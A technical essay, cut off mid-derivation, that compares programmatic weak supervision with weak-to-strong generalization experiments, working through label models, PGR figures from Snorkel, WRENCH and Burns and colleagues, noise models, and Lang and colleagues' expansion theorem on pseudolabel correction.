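# Programmatic weak supervision as an experimental analogue of weak-to-strong generalization

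## Two ways of training a model on imperfect labels

Programmatic weak supervision trains a machine-learning model without hand-labeled training data. People who know the subject write short rules that a computer uses to label a large collection of examples, and the model learns from those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and some examples get none, but the trained model is often more accurate than the rules.

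Weak-to-strong generalization is the same pattern with a small language model in place of the rules. The small model labels the data, and a much larger model trained on those labels outperforms it. Researchers at OpenAI named the pattern in 2023. They wanted a way to study in the laboratory how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which was hard to test directly. If the pattern has the same cause in both settings, years of results on rule-trained models are also evidence about that problem. Whether it does depends on how each setting works in detail.

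### Labels from rules

Ordinary supervised learning starts from examples with known answers, such as several thousand film reviews each marked positive or negative. Labeling film reviews is tedious, but labeling chest X-rays takes radiologists, who have to start again if the project redefines "abnormal" halfway through. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that experts write programs to label the examples instead of labeling each one by hand.

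Their basic unit is the labeling function, a rule or program that gives an example a label or abstains. To abstain is to give no label to that example. In symbols, a labeling function is a map

$$\lambda : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y} \cup \{\varnothing\}$$

from the set of possible examples to the set of labels plus one extra value for "no label". Almost anything fits this description: a keyword search, a database lookup, an existing classifier that someone built for a different purpose, the answers of a single crowd worker. The illustration in the 2016 paper concerns sentences that mention a gene and a disease, where the task is to decide whether the sentence describes the gene as causing the disease. One function looks the pair up in a database, which yields few labels of high accuracy. Another relies on a rough text pattern and yields many labels of lower accuracy. The last one combines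 a database with a pattern.

*Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons not to expect any one of these functions to be good. Simple rules miss most of what a sentence means, so the labels contain errors. People also write rules around common words, so many documents that contain only uncommon words get no label. On the paper's Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, eight label sources were right 68.3% of the time on average, and each labeled between 6.8% and 22.2% of the reviews.

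A toy case shows how the pieces fit together. Take five film reviews and three labeling functions, all invented here except the first function, which follows an example in Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*:

- Rule 1 gives the label positive if the review contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".
- Rule 2 gives positive for "moving" and negative for "waste".
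- Rule 3 gives positive for "watch it again" and negative for "walked out".

Each rule abstains when it finds none of its words. Running the rules over the reviews gives a grid called a label matrix, with one row per review and one column per rule. The table below adds two columns at the end, one for the combined label and one for the true label that a careful human reader would assign.

| Review | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Combined | True |
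|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "An incredible film. I would watch it again tomorrow." | positive | abstains | positive | positive | positive |
| 2. "Horrible script, and a waste of a good cast." | negative | negative | abstains | negative | negative |
| 3. "A horrible villain, a moving story. I would watch it again." | negative | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 4. "The trailer was incredible. The film never gets going." | positive | abstains | abstains | positive | negative |
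| 5. "Two hours of my life that I will not get back." | abstains | abstains | abstains | none | negative |

A label model combines the outputs of several labeling functions into one label per example. In the table, it turns the three rule columns into the combined column. The simplest label model is the majority vote, which takes the most common label among the functions that did not abstain. If positive is +1, negative is −1 and an abstention is 0, the majority vote is the sign of the row's sum. Review 3 is the only one in the table on which the functions disagree. Its row adds up to −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, so the combined label is positive, which happens to be right. Review 5 adds up to 0 and gets no label, as would a one-against-one tie. More elaborate label models estimate each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree, and weight the votes accordingly.

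The combined labels are pseudolabels, meaning training labels that come from a rule or model and may be wrong. Review 4's pseudolabel is wrong because only Rule 1 fired, and it fired on the trailer. Coverage is the share of examples that the supervisor labels, here four reviews out of five, or 80%. The majority vote is right on three of the four covered reviews, while Rule 1 alone is right on only two.

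The last step is to train the end model, the model that learns from the pseudolabels. For text this is usually a pretrained neural network, which has already learned a good deal about language in general. It receives the full text of each review and the pseudolabel, but not the rules, and this makes it possible for the end model to improve on them. In a large enough collection, many reviews that contain "horrible" will also contain phrases like "never gets going", and the end model can learn from the second phrase even though no rule mentions it. It can then label new reviews by itself, including ones like Review 5 where every rule abstains. But it could also learn only the six keywords and phrases, in which case it would repeat the mistake on Review 4 and be guessing on Review 5.

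The 2016 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of labeling functions is enough for the end model's error to shrink with the amount of unlabeled data at the same rate as it would with hand-labeled data. One condition is that an example's text carries no information about the true label beyond what the labeling functions' outputs carry. Lang and colleagues point out that if this held, training an end model would bring no gain.

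In practice there is often a gain. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned data programming into a software system and tested it on four tasks of finding relations in text. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported relations that are real) and recall (the share of real relations that the system finds) into a number from 0 to 100.

| Task | Combined rules | End model | Model trained on hand labels |
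|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | 33.8 | 54.1 | not available |
| Pain levels and body locations in doctors' notes | 74.9 | 81.4 | not available |
| Chemicals that cause diseases, in research abstracts | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in news articles | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The end model beat the combined rules on three tasks and lost to them on the fourth. Most of the improvement came from higher recall, as the end model found relations that the rules had missed. In a separate test of whether the method saves labor, biomedical researchers with little or no experience of Snorkel attended a workshop on it and wrote functions for the marriage task. Their models averaged an F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of hand labeling.

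Four tasks from a system's own developers are thin evidence, and researchers in this field often compared methods on datasets that shared a name but had different rules. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collected 22 datasets with fixed sets of labeling functions so that methods could be compared on the same rules. On IMDb film reviews, five rules with an average accuracy of 69.88% covered 87.58% of the training reviews. The best model trained on their labels reached 88.86%, and the best model trained on gold labels (labels taken to be correct, usually because people have checked them) reached 93.25%. The 19-point gap between the rules and the model trained on their labels somewhat overstates the effect, because 69.88% is an average over single rules and a combination of rules should do better. Also, the 88.86% is the top result among 83 method variants, and its end model went through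 an extra stage of training on its own predictions for unlabeled reviews.

Results vary widely across the rest of the collection. For spam comments on YouTube, the best weakly supervised model scored 98.00%, against 97.52% with gold labels, a difference of about one comment in a test set of 250. For a ten-way classification of chemical and protein relations, where the average rule was right 46.65% of the time, the best weakly supervised model scored 61.56%, against 89.76% with gold labels. On a task of tagging the parts of restaurant queries, the majority vote alone scored an F1 of 48.71, while BERT (a pretrained language model) scored 42.95 after training on the majority vote's labels. An end model can therefore score lower than the rules that trained it. Zhang and colleagues associate this with poor labeling functions, whose noise the end model overfits.

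People still write many labeling functions by hand, but language models now write them too. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes keyword rules from a description of the task. The system adds functions built from small trained classifiers and from pretrained text representations, then discards those with poor estimated accuracy or coverage.

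### Labels from a smaller model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the rules with a model. Their experiment consists of three training runs on the same task:

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, the less capable source of labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples that it did not train on, and it makes mistakes.
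2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do if the labels were not the problem.

The models all came from one series that goes up to GPT-4, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" to describe a small model from this series with about the ability of GPT-2, not GPT-2 itself.

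They summarize each experiment with one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose test accuracy is 60% for the supervisor, 75% for the student and 90% for the strong ceiling. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. It would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

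Since PGR is a ratio, it hides the size of the gap. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one point of improvement gives a PGR of 0.5, and that could easily be noise. PGR is also meaningful only when the ceiling is above the supervisor, as the Snorkel results show. For chemicals and diseases, treating the combined rules as the supervisor and the model trained on hand labels as the ceiling gives (45.3 − 38.5) / (47.3 − 38.5), or about 0.77, which is a sensible summary. For married couples, the same calculation gives −3.2 / −3.2, a perfect score of 1, even though the end model did worse than the rules.

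Burns and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings, first with plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing, but the margin depended heavily on the setting.

The language setting consisted of 22 standard text-classification datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other topics, all converted to yes-or-no questions. With a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. PGR also rose as the student got larger, which is encouraging. "About half" is a loose figure, however, since the median PGR was about 25% for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student.

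In the chess setting, the model has to produce the best move for a puzzle position. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 40% for some supervisor-student pairs close in size and close to zero for the smallest supervisors. For a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks.

The student did worst at reward modeling. A reward model predicts which of two responses from an AI assistant a person would prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. The student usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. This setting is the closest of the three to how companies shape their assistants' behavior, so it probably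 deserves more weight than its single dataset would suggest beside the 22 language datasets.

Some fairly simple changes to training helped, but none worked in all three settings. On the language tasks, the largest gain came from a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak label. It raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With it, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. In chess, results improved when the small model supervised a medium one, which then supervised a larger one. In reward modeling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues present these methods as proofs of concept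 and do not recommend deploying them.

All of these numbers date from 2023 and come from one laboratory's models, but other studies have found the same basic pattern. Lang and colleagues cite several in which a language model trained on another model's answers outperformed that model, in some cases even though the model giving the answers was the less powerful one.

### Why a small model can stand in for a person

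Developers steer current assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a system more capable than any person writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater will often not know whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. The ratings would still contain information, but they would also contain mistakes, concentrated in the cases that are too hard for the rater. A small model that labels data for GPT-4 is in roughly the same position as this rater.

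The substitution makes measurement possible because sentiment tasks and chess puzzles have known answers, which the experimenters can withhold from the student during training and then use to test it. On a task that no person can check, there are no correct labels to train the strong ceiling on, and no way to find out how much of the system's ability the human labels brought out. The setup is also cheap to repeat, since it needs no human raters, and it works for any pair of models and any task with known answers.

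The case for optimism is that the supervisor does not need to teach the student anything new. A model that can write complicated code presumably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for, so the labels only need to indicate which of its existing representations people want it to use. The case against is that the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors included. Burns and colleagues concede that with unlimited training data, plain fine-tuning should produce exact imitation and a PGR of zero. In their experiments, which used limited data and short training, the student learned some of the errors but still outperformed the supervisor.

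They also name two ways their setup may be easier than the real problem. First, future systems could be more prone to imitating their supervisors. Models that train on human writing become very good at predicting what people will say, so a superhuman model might learn to predict its rater's answer. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models. Second, the student may have already seen human-level answers. Its pretraining text probably contains discussions of many of the test tasks by people who could do them, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a superhuman model to learn from.

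Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on the second worry. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise much stronger image models that had learned from images without category labels, and the students still did significantly better than AlexNet. This makes it less likely that leaked answers explain all of the improvement, although image classification is still something people do well. No similar experiment tests the first worry, and the language model experiments don't settle it. Larger students copied their supervisor's errors less, which is encouraging if capable models treat bad labels this way in general, but the result is uninformative if it only reflects how unfamiliar the errors of small models are.

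## How the parts correspond, and what the correspondence is meant to show

Researchers on each side have described the other side's work as a case of their own. Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning "a special type of weakly supervised learning", a term they use for any training on unreliable labels, and they cite the Snorkel work as an example. Lang and colleagues describe training a strong pretrained model on coarse rules as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization. Both can be right, because Burns and colleagues are classifying a training problem, while Lang and colleagues are classifying an effect, in which the student does better than its teacher. Snorkel AI's blog post *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024) also presents the two as one line of work, though the company has built its business around weak supervision.

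Programmatic weak supervision and weak-to-strong generalization share vocabulary, but that is weak evidence that they study the same thing, so it helps to match their parts one by one. The last column of the table describes the case that both kinds of experiment might inform.

| Part | Programmatic weak supervision | Weak-to-strong experiments | People supervising superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
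| Supervisor | Labeling functions, combined by a label model | A small model fine-tuned on correct labels | People who rate the system's outputs |
| Training labels | Pseudolabels, with gaps where every function abstains | The small model's predictions on fresh examples | The ratings |
| Student | The end model, usually a pretrained network | A larger pretrained model | The superhuman system |
| Ceiling | The same end model trained on gold labels | The same student trained on correct labels | Unknown |
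| Measure of success | Accuracy or F1 on a test set with gold labels | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | No direct measure |

The measures in the bottom row differ less than they seem to. For 13 of the 14 classification datasets in WRENCH, Zhang and colleagues report test-set scores for the label model itself, for end models trained on its labels, and for end models trained on gold labels. The exception is the task of finding married couples, which has no gold training labels. PGR can be computed from those three scores alone, and they were published two years before Burns and colleagues defined it.

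### What counts as the supervisor

Take the IMDb film reviews, with five rules. WRENCH includes MeTaL, a label model that weights the rules by their estimated accuracy. Applied directly to the test reviews, it is right 70.96% of the time. BERT scores 80.02% after training on MeTaL's labels and 91.58% after training on gold labels. So

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{80.02 - 70.96}{91.58 - 70.96} = \frac{9.06}{20.62} \approx 0.44$$

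Soft labels, which give the student a probability for each answer instead of a single label, raise BERT from 80.02% to 81.23% and PGR to 0.50. I wouldn't read much into that difference, because the 80.02% is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 2.46 points, or about 0.12 of PGR.

The calculation treats the combined output of the rules as the supervisor. A single rule or the person who wrote the rules could also be treated as the supervisor, and the gain depends heavily on which one is used in the formula.

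| Candidate for the supervisor | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Average single rule, scored only on the reviews it labels | 69.88% | 0.47 |
| Average single rule, guessing on all other reviews | about 55% | 0.69 |
| Combined output of the five rules | 70.96% | 0.44 |
| The person who wrote the rules | 100% by definition | 2.4 |

The two figures for a single rule are rough, because they come from the training reviews and the others come from the test reviews. The average rule labels only 23.60% of reviews. If it had to label every review and flipped a coin for the rest, it would be right about 0.236 × 69.88 + 0.764 × 50 ≈ 55% of the time, and the student's improvement over it would look much larger.

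The formula for performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't give a meaningful result when a person is the weak supervisor. Gold labels are roughly what a careful reader would say, so a careful reader scores 100%, above both the student and the ceiling. A PGR of 2.4 can't be read as the share of the gap that the student recovered.

The combined output is the right choice because it produced the labels that the student learned from. It is also the closest match to Burns and colleagues, who score the weak supervisor on its own predictions, but the match is imperfect. No rule covers about 12% of the IMDb training reviews. If the same holds for the test reviews and the label model guesses on the uncovered ones, then 70.96% accuracy overall means about 74% on the reviews that some rule covers. Part of the student's gain then comes from labeling reviews that no rule covers. The small model in the weak-to-strong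 experiments labels every example, so all of the student's gain there comes from correcting wrong labels. A PGR of 0.44 would therefore not measure quite the same thing in the two settings.

The supervisor's ability still affects what the comparison can show. Someone who writes a rule about the word "horrible" could read any of the reviews and label it correctly, and uses rules only to save time. The small model makes mistakes because it can't do any better, and so does a person who rates code that is too complicated to follow. "Weak" therefore refers to a labor-saving method in the first case and to limited ability in the other two. The student receives flawed labels in all three cases, so the training problem is the same. But only the rule-writer can look at the end model's answers after training and see which ones are wrong.

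Some methods have no separate supervisor. Zhang and colleagues include a method by Ren and colleagues in which one network learns how much to trust each rule while a second learns to classify the text. The two train together, so the labels change as the student learns and there is no fixed supervisor to score. In tagging tasks, the label model with the best average score uses BERT's representation of the text as well as the rules' outputs, which gives the supervisor some of the knowledge that makes the student strong. The table of parts fits pipelines that combine the rules before training the end model, and it fits them best when the label model uses only the rules' outputs.

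### Errors that do not average out

Much of the theory of learning from imperfect labels treats errors as random. The simplest standard model, class-conditional noise, flips each label with a probability that depends only on the true class. It might flip 20% of positive labels and 10% of negative labels, regardless of what the reviews contain.

A student can learn the correct answers despite errors like these. Suppose 1,000 positive reviews are so alike that the student gives them all the same answer. About 800 carry the right label, so the answer that best fits the labels is the correct one, and more data makes this more certain. With unlimited data and error rates below one half, a flexible enough student recovers the true labels and PGR is 1.

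Now suppose a keyword rule labels 1,000 positive reviews that all praise a "horrible villain". It calls every one of them negative, and it would do the same if someone ran it again. More reviews of this kind would only add more wrong labels. A fine-tuned small model behaves the same way, since it gives the same prediction whenever it sees the same input. In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues even had the weak model always produce its most probable move, so that its generated labels contained no randomness either. If $y(x)$ is the true label of an example and $\tilde{y}(x)$ is the supervisor's label, then for every example that the supervisor labels

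$$P(\tilde{y}(x) \neq y(x) \mid x) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The function that best fits these labels is $\tilde{y}$ itself, so a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate it exactly. The student recovers none of the gap here, although the same student recovers the truth under random noise.

Lang and colleagues point out that this rules out the standard noise models. Class-conditional noise requires any two positive reviews to have the same chance of a wrong label, but a rule can give one a chance of 0 and the other a chance of 1. Tsybakov noise, another common model, lets the chance vary from input to input, limits how many inputs have labels close to a coin flip, and takes the more probable label at each input as the target. Where a rule is wrong, the wrong label has probability 1, so the target would be wrong too.

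In a more general model, instance-dependent noise, the chance of error can be any function $\rho(x)$ of the input. Burns and colleagues describe their weak supervisors' errors as "instance-dependent", while Lang and colleagues say that this model is arguably inappropriate because $\rho(x)$ is always 0 or 1. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since a function that only takes the values 0 and 1 is still a function of the input and so fits the description. But guarantees for this kind of noise usually need the true label to be the more probable one at every input, and that fails exactly where the supervisor is wrong.

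Label models often rest on a similar assumption, that each rule is equally accurate across the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues say that real rules often violate this assumption, and they tested the effect. They generated keyword rules for Yelp reviews and YouTube comments and picked the ones whose accuracy varied most between clusters of similar examples. Label models that had performed about equally well on the most accurate rules differed widely in performance on these.

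So repeated draws of a noisy label can't explain the student's gain in either setting, and something has to stop the student from copying the supervisor. The student may group reviews by their general tone rather than by whether they contain the word "horrible". The rule's mistakes would then be scattered among many correctly labeled reviews of the same tone, and the correct labels could outvote them. The theorems of Lang and colleagues formalize a version of this idea.

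Human raters are less consistent than rules. They get tired, change their minds, and disagree with each other, and errors of that sort average out over enough ratings. The errors that worry people about superhuman systems are those that every rater makes for the same reason, such as approving code with a flaw that no person can see. Like the keyword rule's errors, these remain no matter how many ratings are collected.

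### When a language model does the labeling

The most obvious difference between the two settings is that one supervisor is a list of keywords and the other is a neural network. But labeling functions don't have to use keywords, and in WRENCH, two of the ten functions for YouTube comments are existing third-party models.

Language models now enter the process in two ways, and only one of them brings the two settings much closer together. First, they can write the rules, as in the system that Lam and colleagues built. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-writing models such as OpenAI's Codex to produce labeling functions, then combines the outputs with standard label models. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives a language model sentences with their correct labels and asks for general rules based on keywords, or on regular expressions (search patterns for text)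 where keywords aren't enough. Each rule may contain at most ten keywords or ten regular expressions. But a keyword rule written by a language model has the same blind spots as one written by a person, so it will still misread the "horrible villain" example.

A labeling function can also prompt a language model to judge whether a review is positive, and abstain when the model's confidence is low. Lang and colleagues treat this case and the keyword rule identically, though the errors now come from a language model. If there is only one such function and it never abstains, the label model has nothing to combine, and the procedure reduces to the step in which Burns and colleagues train a large model on a small model's labels. One modest difference is that their small model first learned the task from correct labels, which a prompted model may not need.

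The size of the gap between the settings therefore depends on which results someone uses. Most of the text-classification results in WRENCH come from keyword rules and text patterns, which are least like the weak-to-strong experiments. Results from prompted models are more similar.

### The argument in three premises

Using results on rule-trained models as evidence about superhuman AI takes an argument with three premises:

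1. **Same form.** In both settings, a less capable source labels the data, some labels are wrong, and a more capable model trains on them.
2. **Same mechanism.** The end model beats its rules for the same reason that the strong student beats its weak supervisor.
3. **Same conditions.** Whatever makes the gain possible in these experiments is also present when people supervise superhuman models.

Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. If the mechanisms differ, the rule results are weak evidence about the weak-to-strong experiments, but those experiments could still be a good guide to supervising superhuman models. If the conditions don't carry over, neither line of research applies to the real problem.

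There is a good case that programmatic weak supervision and weak-to-strong generalization have the same form. Lang and colleagues define the supervisor as any function that labels each example or abstains, whatever the function is made of. The student is the model in its class that best fits those labels on the covered examples, and the goal is low error against the true labels on all examples. Rules cover part of the data, while Burns and colleagues' small models cover all of it. A theorem that assumes only this setup applies to both.

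Chess and reward modeling can also be treated as classification, since a chess move is a label from a long list and a preference is a yes-or-no label on a pair of responses. Weak supervision has been extended beyond ordinary classification too, and Snorkel AI's post describes labeling functions that rank several items instead of choosing a category. The label model looks for the ranking closest to all of these rankings, where distance is the number of swaps between neighbors needed to turn one ranking into another (312 is two swaps from 123). The post suggests using this to model how people rank a language model's responses.

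Having the same form doesn't establish much, though, because the form is so common. Lang and colleagues trace the observation that a student can outperform its teacher to 2006 work on model compression. The form also doesn't determine whether the student will outperform its teacher. The table below keeps MeTaL as the label model and BERT as the student and changes only the dataset. Scores are accuracies, except for the F1 score on the chemical-disease task.

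| Dataset | Coverage of training examples | Combined rules | BERT trained on their labels | BERT trained on gold labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, news topics | 69.08% | 62.27 | 86.77 | 90.78 | 0.86 |
| Yelp, reviews | 82.78% | 68.30 | 86.92 | 95.48 | 0.69 |
| ChemProt, chemicals and proteins | 85.62% | 51.96 | 55.48 | 89.76 | 0.09 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 87.58% | 70.96 | 80.02 | 91.58 | 0.44 |
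| YouTube, spam comments | 87.70% | 84.00 | 92.32 | 97.52 | 0.62 |
| CDR, chemicals and diseases | 90.72% | 69.61 | 58.48 | 65.39 | not meaningful |
| TREC, types of question | 95.13% | 57.60 | 58.28 | 96.24 | 0.02 |
| SemEval, relations in web text | 100.00% | 71.00 | 71.47 | 95.43 | 0.02 |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) ranges from 0.02 to 0.86 with the same label model and student. On CDR, the rules beat the ceiling and the student scored 11 points below the rules. Burns and colleagues' results also varied widely across their three settings. Because results vary this much within each kind of experiment, similar averages would be poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

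The larger gains tend to come from datasets where the rules left more examples unlabeled, as one would expect if much of the benefit of rule-trained models came from labeling the examples the rules skipped. The weak-to-strong experiments have no such examples. Eight datasets are too few to settle whether this explains the gains, and the numbers are sensitive to details of training. On SemEval, where the rules cover every training example, soft labels from a different label model took BERT from 71.07 to 83.93, a PGR of about 0.53. Correction of wrong labels may therefore be substantial even with full coverage, at least for some ways of combining the rules.

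## Correcting the supervisor's mistakes

When the supervisor labels every example, as on SemEval and in the weak-to-strong experiments, a student can improve on its supervisor only through pseudolabel correction, that is, by being more accurate on examples the supervisor labeled. If rule-trained models and strong students improve for the same reason, as the second premise requires, that reason must lie in pseudolabel correction.

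Lang and colleagues propose an explanation for how a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes. A student that gives similar inputs similar answers can't reproduce a wrong label without also getting similar, correctly labeled examples wrong, so copying the mistake can make it match fewer of the supervisor's labels overall. They turned this idea into a theorem and tested it on film reviews.

### Why an earlier guarantee misses the effect

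Theorists had already proved limits on how often a rule-trained model can be wrong. Lang and colleagues took one such bound, which Fu and colleagues published in 2020, and worked it out for a very simple case. There are two equally common classes and one labeling function, which covers both classes equally often and has the same error rate $\alpha$ on the covered examples of each. Their Proposition 3.1 reduces the bound to

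$$\mathrm{err}(f, y) \le P(S)\cdot 4\alpha(1-\alpha) + P(T)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(f, y)$ is the share of examples on which the student $f$ disagrees with the true label $y$, $S$ is the set of covered examples, and $T$ is the set of uncovered ones.

Suppose the rule labels half of the reviews and is wrong on 20% of those. The bound on the student's error is then 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 = 0.82. Flipping a coin for every review gives an error of 0.50, and following the rule where it applies and flipping a coin elsewhere gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Nearly any student errs on at most 82% of reviews, so the bound can't explain why a good student beats the rule.

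The 0.64 comes from comparing the label model's probabilities with the truth. Since the rule is right 80% of the time, the best label model gives every covered review an 80% chance of having the rule's label and a 20% chance of having the other. These probabilities are off by 0.2 per class, or 0.4 in total, when the rule is right, and by 0.8 per class, or 1.6 in total, when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. On an uncovered review, the label model gives each class 50%, which is off by 1 in total, so the review counts as a full error.

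The original 2020 bound also adds a term for how often the student disagrees with the label model. Lang and colleagues set this term to zero, its most favorable value, so 0.82 is the smallest number the bound could produce here.

Whenever $\alpha$ is below 3/4, $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is larger than $\alpha$, so the bound on covered examples is higher than the rule's error rate. The bound also doesn't depend on the student. It is 0.82 for both GPT-4 and a model that counts words. Any explanation of pseudolabel correction needs a term for what the student can and can't easily learn.

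### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues define which inputs count as similar by giving each example $x$ a neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$. If $x$ is text, the neighborhood could be all fluent paraphrases of $x$. It could also be every input whose representation inside some model lies within a fixed distance of $x$'s. The only formal requirement is symmetry, meaning that if $x$ is a neighbor of $x'$, then $x'$ is a neighbor of $x$. The neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(U)$ of a set $U$ is the union of its members' neighborhoods.

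A student is robust at $x$ if it gives the neighbors of $x$ the same answer as $x$. The chance that a random neighbor gets a different answer is

$$r(f, x) = P\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\big)$$

and the student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if $r(f,x) \le \eta$. With $\eta = 0$, no neighbor gets a different answer. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, because an adversary who searched the whole neighborhood for a trick input would find none. $R(f)$ is the set of examples where the student is robust in this strict sense.

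Let $S_i$ be the covered examples whose true class is $i$, for instance all positive reviews that at least one rule labels. The supervisor labels some of these correctly ($S_i^{good}$) and the rest incorrectly ($S_i^{bad}$), and $\alpha_i$ is the share it labels incorrectly. The theory assumes that $0 < \alpha_i < 1/2$.

Expansion is a property of two sets, $A$ and $B$. It holds if every large enough part of $B$ has neighbors that make up a sizable part of $A$. The formal version, $(c,q)$-expansion on $(A,B)$, concerns a chosen collection $\mathcal{M}$ of parts of $B$. Each part $U$ in the collection has to meet this condition:

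$$P(U \mid B) > q \quad\text{implies}\quad P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c \cdot P(U \mid B)$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.25$, a set that holds half of $B$ must have neighbors in more than 40% of $A$. This requirement doesn't apply to sets that hold a quarter of $B$ or less.

For pseudolabel correction, $B$ is the set of correctly labeled examples and $A$ is the set of wrongly labeled ones. Requiring every subset of $B$ to expand would be needlessly strict, since most subsets are unrelated to how any student behaves. The collection of sets that must expand therefore has one set for each model $f$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible students, containing the examples in $S_i^{good}$ on which $f$ is correct and robust. Expansion therefore depends on the student's class as well as on the data.

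### What it costs to copy a mistake

Suppose a rule labels 100 positive reviews, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. The reviews fall into 20 groups of five paraphrases, and the rule mislabels one review in each group. The student gives all five reviews in a group the same label.

For each group, the student can predict "positive" and contradict one label, or predict "negative" and contradict four. A student that fits the labels as closely as possible will predict "positive" every time. It then contradicts 20 of the 100 labels and makes no mistakes.

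If the 20 wrong labels instead fill four whole groups, the student can match all of them without contradicting any correct label, so it copies every mistake. The rule's error rate is 20% in both cases, and only the position of the errors differs.

The theorem rests on the same accounting. Let $u$ be the share of wrongly labeled examples that the student gets right, and let $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y})$ be the share of all covered examples on which it disagrees with the supervisor's labels $\tilde{y}$. With two classes, the student can disagree with the supervisor by correcting a wrong label or by spoiling a right one. Counting both kinds gives, within a class,

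$$\mathrm{err}(f,y) = \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y}) + \alpha(1 - 2u)$$

Anyone can measure the disagreement term without knowing the true labels. The unknown is $u$, and expansion gives a lower limit on it in three steps:

1. Take the correctly labeled examples that the student gets right and where it is robust. If the student fits the labels reasonably well, this set is large.
2. By expansion, the neighbors of this set include a large share of the wrongly labeled examples.
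3. By robustness, the student gives those neighbors the same answer. They belong to the same true class, so the answer is right for them too, even though their labels are wrong.

Theorem 4.1 puts this into one inequality. It has two conditions. First, the collection of robust, correct sets must satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{bad}, S_i^{good})$ with $q < \frac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha_i)$. Second, the student must fit the labels and be robust often enough:

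$$P\big(f(x) \neq \tilde{y}(x) \text{ or } f \text{ not robust at } x \mid S_i\big) \le \frac{1 - \alpha_i + 3c\alpha_i}{4}$$

The student's true error on the covered examples of class $i$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \le \frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\, P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i\big) + \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i) + \alpha_i\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\overline{R(f)}$ is the set of examples at which the student is not robust.

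If the student is robust everywhere, the second condition means that it gets at least three quarters of the correctly labeled examples right. Expansion then implies $u \ge \frac{3}{4}c$, and substituting this into the accounting identity gives the last two terms of the theorem. The first term comes from imperfect robustness.

Without knowing $u$, the best available bound is the disagreement plus the supervisor's error rate $\alpha_i$, so it can never be below $\alpha_i$. Theorem 4.1 gives a bound below $\alpha_i$ when the disagreement and the robustness term sum to less than $\frac{3}{2}c\alpha_i$. For a rule that is wrong 20% of the time and $c = 0.5$, the sum must be under 0.15.

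In the example with one wrong label per group, $c$ is 1 and the disagreement is 0.20, so the theorem gives 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.10. That is half the rule's error rate, though the student actually makes no mistakes. A tighter version in the same paper replaces the fixed three quarters with the student's actual fit:

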